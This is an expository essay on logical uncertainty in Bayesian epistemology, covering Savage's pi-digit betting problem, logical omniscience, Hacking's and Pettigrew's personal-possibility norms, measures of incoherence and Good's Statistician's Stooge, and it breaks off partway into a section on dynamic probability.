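# Mathematical proofs as evidence: when to update on a computed proof and when not to compute it

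## Why is uncertainty about a provable fact a problem for decision theory?

A mathematical proof shows that a statement follows from axioms someone already accepts. In one sense it adds nothing, because the axioms fixed the answer before anyone wrote the proof. But people who accept the axioms of arithmetic still don't know most of what follows from them, and finding out takes time, paper and computing power. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, including what a known computer program will output. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have asked whether a proof should change beliefs as an observation does, and when finding a proof is worth the effort.

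A standard example comes from a short 1967 paper by the American statistician Leonard Savage on difficulties in his own theory of rational choice. A person has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. Under Savage's theory, a rational person acts on all the logical implications of what he knows. The definition of pi implies every digit, so to comply with the theory the person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and the computer time costs $20. A blind guess among ten digits is worth $1 on average, while computing the digit guarantees the prize but leaves the person $10 poorer, so the sensible choice is to guess. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not show it.

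### Credences, choices and bets

Savage's theory is Bayesian, so it treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.55 in it. Most Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the axioms of probability, a view called probabilism. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) gives one version of the axioms: every logical truth has probability 1, no proposition has a negative probability, and when two propositions logically exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. For example, the probability of rolling a one or a two on a fair die is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

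Credences matter to decision theory because they help to settle what to do. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) analyses a choice into states of the world, acts, and the consequence of each act in each state. Its example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. A utility is a number for how much the agent values a consequence, and the expected utility of an act is the sum, over the states, of credence times utility. Suppose the omelet is worth one unit per egg, a ruined bowl is worth zero, and washing a saucer subtracts half a unit. If the cook's credence that the egg is good is 0.8, using the bowl has expected utility 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, using the saucer has 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3, and throwing the egg away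 has 5, so the cook should use the saucer. At a credence of 0.95, the cook should use the bowl, which has expected utility 5.7 against 5.45 for the saucer. The framework can therefore determine when the egg is worth inspecting.

When the cook does look, his credences change. The usual rule for changing them is conditionalisation. An agent that learns E replaces its credence in H with its earlier credence in H given E. It drops every possibility that E excludes and scales up its credences in the rest so that they sum to 1. If an agent learns that a fair die has landed on an even number, for example, it drops one, three and five, and its credence in a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

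One influential argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is based on betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and assumes that a credence of 0.75 makes $75 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100. This agent will pay $75 for a bet on the proposition and $30 for a bet on its negation. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent spends $105 to receive $100. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which are each acceptable given the agent's credences but together lose money in every possibility considered. Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms relative to a stated set of possibilities, and nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent who bets according to coherent credences.

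### From the axioms to omniscience

Savage's difficulty already follows from these harmless-looking rules. Let T be a theorem, A the conjunction of the axioms that its proof uses, and c the agent's credence.

1. Since T follows from A, the propositions A and not-T exclude each other. The probability of "A or not-T" is therefore c(A) + c(not-T), and this cannot exceed 1.
2. "T or not-T" is a logical truth whose two halves exclude each other, so c(not-T) = 1 − c(T). Putting this into the first line gives c(A) ≤ c(T): a consequence is at least as probable as what entails it.
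3. The agent is certain of the axioms, so c(A) = 1, and hence c(T) = 1.

The argument does not depend on the length of the proof. A theorem with a one-line proof and a theorem with a thousand-page proof both get probability 1, and anything the axioms refute gets 0. An agent who satisfies the axioms of probability is therefore logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what it knows. The agent must also give equivalent statements equal credence. Dogramaci mentions the axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma, three statements of set theory that are equivalent given its other standard axioms. By this standard, anyone who thought one of them more likely than another before the proof of their equivalence was irrational.

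The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Take an agent with a credence of 0.5 that some remote digit of pi is odd and 0.5 that it is even. These credences sum to 1, so they look coherent. But suppose the digit is odd. The agent will pay $50 for a bet that returns $100 if the digit is even. Since the digit is even in no logically possible state, the agent loses $50 in every possible state, and this one bet is enough for a Dutch book. A bookmaker could exploit the agent with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 knowing only that agent's prices, but must know the digit to exploit this one. Losing money to someone better informed is not obviously a sign of irrationality, and the philosopher Ian Hacking's remedy, also from 1967, was to reconsider which states should count as possible.

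How much omniscience follows depends on the wording of the first axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that some versions give probability 1 only to the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), others to all logical truths, and others to all necessary truths, which on the usual view include all of mathematics. The narrowest version allows uncertainty about the digit of pi, because propositional logic treats "the digit is odd" as a single unanalysed letter. But Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, using a table with four rows. Surely the student can rationally start out less than certain and grow more confident as each row comes out true, yet even the narrowest axiom requires certainty from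 the outset. Tables also grow quickly, and one for a formula with a hundred letters has more than 10³⁰ rows.

This is harmless in many of the problems for which people first used Bayesian methods. Pettigrew gives the case of someone weighing two hypotheses about the bias of a coin after twenty tosses. The hypotheses and possible results are easy to survey, and anyone who understands the set-up can easily see the logical relations among them, such as that the coin landed tails if it did not land heads.

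Savage had seen the limits of this long before 1967. His list of things a person might be uncertain about includes whether an egg is rotten, yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago and the complete decimal expansion of pi. He called pi "a little anomalous" because the person could in principle remove the ignorance by thinking hard enough. In a footnote he accepted that a logical person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", and for that reason he doubted that the mathematician George Pólya's programme for a theory of the probability of conjectures could become fully formal. He also saw that nobody is logical in this sense, because a person who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could recite the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand and would have no use for studying mathematics. Savage wanted the theory mainly as a check on the consistency of his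 own decisions.

Savage made an informal allowance for the time and effort that thinking takes. He wrote that one should look before one leaps only so far as the looking is not unreasonably slow or expensive, and that applying the principle in full to planning a picnic or playing chess is beyond human power. He advised using judgment and experience to carve out a problem small enough to handle. But this advice is not part of his postulates. Under them, computing the digit is not an act whose time and effort can be weighed, as breaking the egg into a saucer is.

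### Is omniscience a reasonable ideal?

Many Bayesians reply that their theory describes a perfectly rational agent, whom real people can only approximate. They have a serious argument for this. Most people agree that someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, is making a mistake in not accepting q. But chains of such small steps reach every consequence in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If it is irrational not to take any one of these steps, then a perfectly rational agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

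Dogramaci answers that perfect rationality is different from unlimited speed and memory, so failing to calculate faster is not irrational. Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he proposes that an agent must accept a consequence of what it knows only if it has, or ought to have, an interest in the matter, and only if the consequence is simple or the agent recognises that it follows. Somebody who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and knows she is near one, should conclude that she is in danger, but she need not also work out Fermat's last theorem. The person in Savage's example has money on the digit and so has reason to care about it, which means the interest condition alone cannot excuse him. The second condition excuses him because, although the digit follows from what he knows, the derivation is too long for him to see that it does.

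In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber objects that Bayesians treat ignorance of worldly facts as unfortunate but ignorance of logical facts as irrational. He sees no more irrationality in failing to know the least prime above one million than in failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Both answers take work to find. This seems right about Savage's person, for whom not having opened a book of digits would be much the same obstacle as not having done the calculation.

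Allowing credences between 0 and 1 for provable statements still leaves a problem. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski ask whether the googolth digit of pi (digit number 10¹⁰⁰) is odd. A credence of 0.5 seems natural, but it gives positive probability to a logical falsehood, and in classical logic a falsehood implies everything. Call the false answer Q. Then Q implies that the bettor will win a billion dollars, so a bet on the digit would seem to be worth at least half a billion. But Q also implies that the bettor will lose a billion, so the calculation yields no sensible price. An account of logical uncertainty therefore has to explain how an agent can reason about a possibility that is contradictory, unknown to the agent, without drawing every conclusion from it.

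### Too expensive, unknown, impossible

Hacking pointed out that Savage's example, a digit of pi, is the mildest of three versions of the difficulty. The person knows a method that is certain to give the digit and lacks only a good enough reason to use it. He could follow the theory's advice, but doing so would be wasteful.

In other cases nobody knows a method. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, a mathematician who wanted to comply with the axioms had no calculation to run except a blind search through all possible proofs. The first proof Wiles presented in public did not settle the matter because, as Dogramaci recalls, it contained an error.

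Worse, some classes of questions have no general method for answering them. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. Individual sentences may still have short proofs, but no machine could sort all of them correctly, however long it ran, so none could be certain of exactly the logical truths. Appealing to ideal agents is hardest to defend here, because an agent that met this standard would have to be something other than a computer, not just a person with more patience or a faster machine.

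### What a solution would have to settle

Savage's example combines several questions that can have different answers. One is whether the person's uncertainty about the digit is legitimate or whether it is right to count it as a defect, as the theory does. It is hard to see how such uncertainty could always be a defect in a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and computing power. But anyone who takes this view still has to explain which credences are acceptable once omniscience is no longer required, because the axioms were what ruled out the foolish ones.

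An agent cannot use conditionalisation to update its credences on a proof as long as theorems have probability 1. If c(T) = 1, then for any hypothesis H the credence in H given T is c(H and T) / c(T) = c(H), so learning T does not change the credence in H. As Garber observes, either conditionalisation cannot account for logical learning or the notion of coherence has to change so that a logical truth can start with a credence below 1.

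The orthodox theory also gives little useful guidance on whether a proof is worth obtaining. An omniscient agent gains nothing by computing a digit of pi, since it is already certain of it, and a real person can imitate that agent only by computing the digit whatever the cost. A bounded agent needs a rule between never computing and always computing, and what it should do can change even when its uncertainty doesn't. If the prize for naming the digit is $10 and the computation costs $20, Savage's person does better to guess. If the prize rises to $100, a guess is worth $10 on average and the computation nets $80, so he should compute, although his knowledge of pi hasn't changed.

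## Can an agent be unsure of a theorem and still be coherent?

Only a bookmaker who has already worked out a digit of pi can exploit a bettor who is unsure of it. Hacking built his 1967 reply to Savage on this fact. He kept the betting argument but changed the test for a sure loser, so that a bettor is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than the bettor can be sure of winning money from him.

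In the textbook argument, a bet pays out in every state where the proposition is true, whether or not anyone knows it. In Hacking's version, it pays out only when somebody finds out the outcome. Two people who bet on a digit of pi settle up after one of them calculates it, and until then both have to allow for either result. Prices of $75 and $30 for bets on a proposition and its negation are still incoherent, but prices of $50 and $50 give an equally ignorant bookmaker no guaranteed profit.

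The phrase "knows no more" needs a careful definition. A bookmaker with the same axioms and a faster computer knows nothing extra when the betting opens, but may know the digit a minute later. Limits on computing power are easier to define exactly than limits on knowledge. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproven statements using ideas from the theory of algorithms, and discusses arbitrage (riskless profit from mismatched prices) among traders with limited computing resources.

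Because Hacking's bets pay on discovery, their fair prices can also differ from the bettor's confidence when nobody knows how to settle a conjecture. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.9 in a conjecture about all whole numbers. If it is true, she thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will prove it in her lifetime. If it is false, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a computer search will find a counterexample. Her probability that someone will settle the question is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, of which 0.09 comes from the conjecture being true. If the parties return the stakes on an unsettled bet, her fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the conjecture is proved is 0.09/0.14 of $100, or about $64, rather than the $90 that matches her credence. Bets on a digit of pi avoid this problem because a known method will settle the digit either way.

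### Which possibilities count?

A Dutch book has to lose money in every possibility considered, so the argument depends on which possibilities those are. Pettigrew tests definitions of an irrational choice. Calling a choice irrational whenever an alternative would in fact have turned out better is too harsh, because it would make anyone who loses a sensible bet irrational. Requiring the alternative to be better in every metaphysically possible state, meaning every way the world could really have been, is still too harsh. For example, Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so in no such state was Carmichael a protégé of Ella Baker while Ture was not. Yet a person who has never heard that they were the same man can't rule that out.

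Admitting every logically possible state solves the problem of the two names, but it still leaves out a state in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and there are only finitely many primes. An agent who has not reasoned long enough may not have ruled out that state either. Pettigrew therefore settles, as Hacking did, on personal possibilities, which are the states the agent has not yet ruled out. If one option is worse than another in all of these, choosing it is a mistake from the agent's own point of view. If it is worse only when some of these states are left out, someone better informed could see the mistake, but the agent could not.

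Hacking came to define a personal possibility as anything that could be true for all the person knows. Pettigrew avoids this definition because he wants a theory that works even if people have credences but no all-or-nothing beliefs or knowledge. For him, a person rules out a possibility through any mental activity that can exclude it. Seeing a goat excludes the states in which no goat is there. Hearing that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup excludes the states in which England won it, provided the person has already excluded states with two winners. Completing a truth table excludes the states in which the formula is false.

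A possibility in which arithmetic holds but there are only finitely many primes is strange, and Pettigrew leaves open what such possibilities are. He requires only that each possibility make every proposition in which the agent has a credence either true or false. A possibility can make a proposition true without making all of its consequences true. This helps with Bloom and Demski's puzzle about the googolth digit of pi, in which the false answer implies both winning and losing a billion dollars. An agent who has derived neither implication can consider the false answer without associating it with a billion-dollar gain or loss.

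### Personal Probabilism

Pettigrew calls the resulting norm Personal Probabilism. It represents each of the agent's personal possibilities as a row of numbers, with 1 for each proposition true in that possibility and 0 for each false one. The agent's credences must be a weighted average of these rows, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences avoid a Dutch book over a set of possibilities if and only if they are such an average of the rows for that set. If the set contains exactly the logically possible states, the norm is ordinary probabilism, which requires logical omniscience.

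In Pettigrew's example, an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B". At first the agent has not looked at their logical form and knows of no connection between them, so all eight combinations of truth values are personally possible.

| A | B | C | After learning that C is "A or B" | After also learning that A and B are incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
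| true | true | true | possible | ruled out |
| true | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| true | false | true | possible | possible |
| true | false | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | true | true | possible | possible |
| false | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | false | true | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | false | false | possible | possible |

With eight possibilities, the norm permits any credences from 0 to 1. The agent may have a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.2 in C, although A entails C. It will then pay $70 for a $100 bet on A and sell a $100 bet on C for $20. These bets look foolish to anyone who sees that A entails C, but they are not a Dutch book, because the agent still considers it possible that A is true and C is false, in which case it would gain $50.

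The agent then learns that C is "A or B", which rules out four possibilities. Let x be the weight on A and B both being true, y the weight on A alone and z the weight on B alone, with the rest on neither. Then c(A) = x + y, c(B) = x + z and c(C) = x + y + z. Because no weight is negative, c(A) and c(B) must each be at most c(C). And because c(A) + c(B) exceeds c(C) by x, c(C) must be at most c(A) + c(B). Credences of 0.7 in A and 0.2 in C now violate the first of these constraints, and the agent would lose at least $50 on the same two bets in all four remaining possibilities.

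Finally the agent learns that A and B are incompatible. This rules out the possibility in which both are true, so x is zero and c(C) must equal c(A) + c(B), which is the ordinary addition axiom. In this way, the usual axioms apply again as the agent learns more logic. Once it learns that a sentence is a logical truth, it must give that sentence credence 1, and once it learns what "and" and "or" mean in a sentence, it must obey the corresponding sums. The agent never had a credence in the statement "C is A or B". It learned the statement by dropping possibilities, and Pettigrew has a separate updating rule for this.

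An argument from accuracy leads to the same norm. One common way to score a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. An agent with a credence of 0.5 that some digit of pi is odd scores 0.25 either way. Moving to 0.6 would improve the score to 0.16 if the digit is odd but worsen it to 0.36 if the digit is even, and no other credence does better than 0.5 in both cases. But if the digit is odd and only logically possible states count, a credence of 1 does better in all of them, so the argument rules out 0.5. Pettigrew uses a general theorem that, for a wide class of scores, the credences that no alternative beats in every possibility are again the weighted averages. Both arguments for omniscience therefore fail at the same step, where they count only logically possible states.

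### Does the norm demand anything?

Dogramaci worries that such a norm is empty. For any proposition, however obvious, someone might not yet have ruled out that it is false, and their doubt would then not be irrational under the norm.

Pettigrew answers that this conflates two claims. There is no proposition that the norm requires everyone to be certain of, but it can still require some people to be certain of some propositions. He uses himself as an example. He has taught logic many times, and has derived the formula (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) in several proof systems and checked it by truth table. He has ruled out every possibility in which it is false, so the norm requires him to be certain of it. He could still break the norm if something interrupted the process by which his deductions normally set his credences, and left his credence in the formula at 0.5.

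The reply succeeds as a point of logic, and the norm can be violated in more ordinary ways than by a malfunction. Anyone who knows that C is "A or B" and still thinks C less likely than A has violated it. But Dogramaci's complaint does identify what Hacking and Pettigrew give up. Coherence used to be a property of the credences themselves, so anyone with enough logic could check it from a list of them. Under Personal Probabilism, two people can both have credences of 0.7 in A and 0.2 in C, yet only the one who has noticed that C is "A or B" is incoherent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent under Hacking's proposal. The distinction seems to remain, but it depends on a person's history of thinking, which an outsider usually can't see.

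The norm is also lenient on people who don't reason, since someone who never reasons about A, B and C may think anything about them. Pettigrew would criticise such a person for passing up easy reasoning that would have improved their choices, but not for incoherence. Dogramaci also accepts Hacking's idea, but adds it to a framework of norms for revising credences over time. Under one of these norms, a person must revise a credence on acquiring a proof that gives them knowledge of a logical truth, so someone who reads and understands such a proof but doesn't revise the credence violates the norm.

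A harder objection is that Personal Probabilism may still require a smaller form of omniscience. Ordinary probabilism asks people to be certain of complicated tautologies that they haven't recognised, while Personal Probabilism asks them to be certain of whatever is true in all their personal possibilities, which they might also fail to recognise. Pettigrew denies that they could fail in this way. A proposition is true in all of a person's possibilities only if that person's own thinking has excluded every alternative, and he holds that this cannot happen without the person realising it.

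This seems too quick. Suppose someone has read the printed digits in a sudoku and understands the rule that no digit may appear twice in a row, column or box. Each of these facts excludes some ways of filling the grid, and together they exclude all but one. Pettigrew suggests, as one way to complete his account, that a reliable mental process rules out every possibility that is not in the set it ends with. On that reading, she has ruled out every wrong solution before she starts solving the puzzle, and the norm requires her to be certain of all 81 squares. He could reply that she has not ruled out a wrong solution until she has combined the facts that exclude it. But then the theory needs an account of what combining them involves, and he leaves the modelling of actual logical reasoning to others.

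The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this missing account is the central issue. People who fail to draw a conclusion often have all the information they need but have not put it together in a form they can act on. For example, a chess player may overlook that a move allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz doubts that it helps to credit the player with some confidence in an impossible situation where the move was safe, and wonders what such a situation would be. In his view, a model of logical ignorance has to describe how an agent stores and retrieves information and how this affects its choices. His objection is strong against using impossible possibilities to explain the oversight, but weaker against using them to say which bets the player could reasonably have accepted beforehand, which was Hacking's purpose.

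### Limiting the sentences instead

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman also concludes that an agent can be unsure of a theorem and still be coherent, but he does so by restricting the sentences and inferences the agent uses at one time. A local algebra is a finite set of sentences together with everything the agent can build from them using "and", "or" and "not". The agent's credences must respect the logical relations available within that set, but may ignore those whose proofs would need sentences from outside it. Logically equivalent sentences therefore need not receive equal credence.

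For example, suppose the stock contains "2,021 is prime", "2,021 is divisible by 3" and "2,021 is divisible by 5", and the agent sees that 2,021 can't be prime if it is divisible by 3 or 5. Its credences in "prime" and "divisible by 3" can then sum to at most 1. If the agent divides by 3 and by 5 and finds remainders, it can rule out both of those sentences and still have a credence of, say, 0.3 that 2,021 is prime. The number is actually 43 × 47, but "2,021 is divisible by 43" isn't in the stock. When the agent adds that sentence and does the division, it is working in a larger algebra, and its credence in "prime" has to fall to 0.

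Seidenfeld and colleagues group Gaifman's proposal with Garber's, which keeps only the propositional connectives, and with de Finetti's own theory, which requires someone with prices for A and for B to have a price for their sum but not for "A or B". One of their two complaints about such proposals is that people's reasoning need not match any of these weakened rules. A mathematician may know a deep theorem about primes and overlook an easy consequence of it, but a list of permitted inferences that includes the theorem's proof will usually include the consequence as well. Pettigrew sees it as an advantage of his own account that it doesn't confine a person's reasoning at any one time to an impoverished language.

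Their other complaint is that these proposals come without a decision theory. In de Finetti's framework, a bet is a rule that fixes a payment in each state. "2,021 is prime" and "2,021 has no divisor between 2 and 44" are true in the same states, so tickets on the two sentences always pay the same amount, and the theory treats them as the same ticket. Gaifman's agent may still price them differently. Judging whether that is wise requires a state in which the tickets pay differently, but a local algebra supplies only sentences and credences, so it leaves unsettled what a bet on a sentence pays. Personal possibilities settle this because each one makes every sentence true or false, and a ticket can pay accordingly. However, some of the states in which it pays could never come about.

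### Incoherent, but by how much?

In *What kind of uncertainty is that?* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed keeping the ordinary states and giving up the claim that the uncertain agent is coherent. They returned to this proposal in 2019. They use de Finetti's betting game, in which a bookie names a price p for a quantity X and a gambler then chooses a positive or negative number α, which sets the size and direction of the bet. The bookie receives α(X − p).

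Now let X be the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2 in every state. A bookie who considers all ten digits equally likely will name their average, 4.5, as the price. The gambler chooses α = 1 and the bookie loses 2.5 for certain. In an ordinary space of states, 2 is the only coherent price. The three authors accept this, but point out that de Finetti's criterion is very coarse. A forecaster who rounds coherent probabilities to ten decimal places may end up with numbers that don't quite sum to 1, and so may one who rounds to two places. The criterion puts both in the same class as somebody whose prices are far from coherent.

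In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore define a bookie's rate of incoherence as his guaranteed loss divided by a measure of the size of the bets, for whichever combination of bets makes this ratio largest. They divide by size because doubling the bets doubles the loss but doesn't make the bookie's prices any worse. Suppose a bookie will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if an event happens, and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. He pays $1.20 and gets back $1, a sure loss of 20 cents on total stakes of $2, so the rate is 0.1.

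How we measure the size of a bet matters for mathematical facts. One measure that seems natural, the bookie's escrow (the deposit that would cover the most he could lose), makes all wrong prices for a constant equally incoherent. When X is a constant, the most he can lose is also what he is certain to lose, so the ratio of sure loss to escrow is always 1. A price of 4.5 for the sixth decimal of pi, which is 2, would then be as incoherent as a price of 2.01. The neutral rate divides the sure loss by the absolute value of α instead. For a constant with value c and price P, this rate equals |c − P|, which is 2.5 for the price of 4.5 and 0.01 for the price of 2.01.

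The neutral rate has drawbacks. Schervish and colleagues could find no interpretation of it in terms of betting practice, whereas an escrow is a deposit that someone might demand. It also depends on units. If the bookie prices ten times the digit at 45, his rate is 25 instead of 2.5. They don't find this troubling, since nothing obliges an incoherent bookie to price ten times a quantity at ten times his price for the quantity itself. *Measures of incoherence* also does not settle how incoherence should be measured. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares measures based on Dutch book losses with measures based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and favours one Dutch book measure and a distance measure that corresponds to it.

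A more serious difficulty is that, for a mathematical constant, the neutral rate is just the size of the error. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over the ten digits has a credence of 0.1 in the true sentence "the sixth decimal is 2", so her rate is 0.9. Someone who is 95% sure of the right digit because he dreamed it has a rate of 0.05. He is closer to the truth but has reasoned worse, and incoherence is supposed to be a fault in reasoning. An agent also can't work out its own rate without knowing the answer. Whatever the drawbacks of Hacking's test, the even spread passes it.

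An agent could avoid incoherence by declining to bet. Seidenfeld and colleagues let a bookie set separate buying and selling prices and refuse any price in between. Someone with no idea what a digit is could then offer to buy a $1 bet on it only for nothing and to sell one only for the full dollar. Those prices are coherent, but they don't help Savage's person, who must risk money on the digit.

### Reasoning from an incoherent position

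If uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, the agent still needs a way to proceed. Seidenfeld and colleagues advise the agent not to become more incoherent. Suppose a bookie sets prices for n events, exactly one of which will happen, and the prices sum to q, which may differ from 1. To price a new ticket that pays x₁ if the first event happens, x₂ if the second does, and so on, he multiplies each payment by his price for the event and adds the results. The total, μ, is called a pseudo-expectation because the prices need not be probabilities.

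If q is 1, the only price that does not raise his rate is μ, as for any Bayesian. If q is less than 1, a range of prices is safe. For example, if three events are priced at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, then q is 0.8. A ticket that pays $0, $10 or $20 on those events, respectively, has a pseudo-expectation of 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = $7. Measured by the gambler's escrow, any price from $7 to $11 leaves the rate unchanged. The endpoints come from placing the missing 0.2 of probability entirely on the lowest payment or entirely on the highest. The bookie's escrow gives a narrower range, from $8 to $10.

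Suppose the bookie has to price a conditional bet on the third event against the first, which is called off if the second happens. A coherent bettor would divide the probability of the third by the combined probability of the first and third. The incoherent bookie can do the same with his own numbers, which gives 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. A price calculated this way is always within the safe range. On this account, following Bayes' rule makes sense even for someone whose credences aren't probabilities.

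These guarantees don't cover some mathematical errors. The theorem assumes that the prices guarantee a loss only in combination, and that no single price does so by itself. A price of 10 cents for a $1 bet on "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" guarantees a loss by itself, because the digit is 2 and a gambler can buy the bet for 10 cents and collect the dollar. For this kind of error, Seidenfeld and colleagues use the neutral rate instead, and they need a different argument to show that calculation reduces it.

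### The Statistician's Stooge

The argument starts from the Statistician's Stooge, a device of the British statistician I. J. Good. The Stooge is an assistant who sees all the data but tells the statistician only what she has asked to hear, so that she can avoid learning too much. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Stooge to turn a question about pi into an ordinary estimation problem.

The statistician in the example knows pi to five decimals, 3.14159, and wants the sixth. Her uncertainty about arithmetic also makes her unsure of one of her own probabilities, for an event as random as the roll of a die. If someone picks a point at random inside a circle, the probability that it falls inside an inscribed square is the ratio of the two areas, 2/pi. With five decimals of pi, she can calculate this only as far as 0.6366, and she knows that the next digit is 1 or 2. If she is offered a bet on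 the square at a price of 0.63662, she cannot tell whether it is favourable.

The Stooge proceeds as follows.

1. He draws a circle of radius √2 around the origin. Its area is 2 × pi. The inscribed square has corners at (±1, ±1) and an area of 4, so a random point falls in it with probability 2/pi.
2. He draws n points at random from the circle and checks for each whether both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The check doesn't use the value of pi.
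3. He tells the statistician only how many points fell in "a region", without saying that the region is the inscribed square. As far as she knows, the probability θ of hitting it could be any number from 0 to 1, and she starts with a uniform distribution over them.
4. She updates on the reported hits by conditionalisation. In the example n is 10¹⁶ and the proportion of hits is 0.63661977236. She ends up more than 99.9% sure that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990.
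5. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/pi, and every value of θ in that interval gives pi a sixth decimal of 2. He reports that her probability for the digit 2 is at least 0.999.

At a billion points per second, this method would take almost four months to find the digit, while a textbook series for pi gives it in a few lines of arithmetic. The example is meant to show that a coherent Bayesian can learn a mathematical fact from a computation, but it works only because the Stooge hides from the statistician that the region is the inscribed square. A Bayesian is supposed to use all the evidence she has. If the statistician knew what the region was, the standard theory would make her certain from the outset that θ was exactly 2/pi, and therefore certain of every digit. Seidenfeld and colleagues also ask how she could tell the Stooge what to hide. To set up the substitute problem, someone has to state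 precisely which mathematical facts she has overlooked, and she is badly placed to do that.

They therefore run the same calculation without the secrecy. The statistician knows that the region is the square and concedes that a uniform distribution over θ is incoherent, but she updates by Bayes' rule anyway. With probability 1, her credences concentrate on the true value of θ if three conditions hold: the data are independent draws, the probabilities she gives them for each value of θ are coherent and differ from one value to another, and her starting distribution excludes no value. As her credences concentrate, her neutral rate of incoherence falls towards 0. She has used ordinary statistical methods to correct a mistaken distribution for a constant.

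This result applies to repeated random draws when the probability of each draw is known under every candidate answer. Sampling methods for estimating an area fit this description well enough. But a mathematician halfway through a proof doesn't know how probable the next line would be if the theorem were false.

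## How should an agent's beliefs change when it obtains a proof?

Conditionalisation updates the credences an agent had before it learned something, but under the ordinary probability axioms its credence in every theorem is already 1, so a proof cannot change it. Some people accept this and think the axioms of mathematics fix one true distribution over provable statements. An agent with different credences has then made a mistake, even though working out the right ones may take more steps than any machine could perform. Others think an agent should treat a proof like any other data. Just as people have credences about a die before they roll it, an agent without a proof should have credences that the proof would change. It can then consider whether the proof is worth the computation before computing it.

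A toy example shows where the two sides part. A robot sees that it is raining, so c(rain) = 1. Its axioms imply that rain makes the grass wet, but it runs out of time before deriving this and settles on c(wet) = 0.5. Defenders of the single distribution say the robot has broken the product rule, because

c(wet) ≥ c(wet and rain) = c(rain) × c(wet given rain) = 1 × 1 = 1.

But this takes c(wet given rain) = 1 to be one of the robot's credences, and that is exactly what the robot has not worked out. It is certain only that the grass is wet given both rain and "rain implies wet". Suppose its credence in the implication is 0.5. Then c(wet given rain) is the sum of two terms:

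- c(wet given rain and the implication) × c(the implication given rain) = 1 × 0.5
- c(wet given rain and no implication) × c(no implication given rain) = 0 × 0.5

The total is 0.5, so c(wet and rain) is also 0.5, and the robot's credences satisfy the product rule. When a proof raises the robot's credence in the implication to 1, the total becomes 1.

This answers the charge against the robot, but it explains less than it seems to. The zero in the second term is correct only if the grass is certain to be dry when it rains and the implication is false. This holds if "rain implies wet" means only "not both rain and dry grass", as in a truth table. But on this reading, when it rains, the implication is true exactly when the grass is wet. The robot's credence in the implication given rain therefore equals its credence in wet grass given rain, and the equation reduces to c(wet given rain) = c(wet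 given rain), which holds for every agent regardless of what it has proved.

The truth-table reading also makes the implication from rain to wet grass too easy to establish. Seeing that the grass is wet would establish it, and so would seeing that there is no rain. Learning the implication could also never make rain more likely. For example, if c(rain) is 0.4 and c(wet given rain) is 0.5, the possibility of rain and dry grass has a credence of 0.2. Ruling it out leaves 0.8, of which rain has 0.2, so c(rain) falls to 0.25. Yet scientists often become more confident in a theory when they prove that it implies something they already know. An account of their reasoning must treat "H entails E" as a separate proposition, which the agent can doubt even when it is sure that H and E are both true.

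### Dynamic probability

I. J. Good tried to do without the extra proposition. In his theory, which he called evolving and later dynamic probability, credences can change through thought alone. Even if a hypothesis H implies E, the agent's credence in E given H becomes 1 only when the agent sees the implication. The agent then adjusts its other credences, with the goal of making them as coherent as its knowledge of logic allows.

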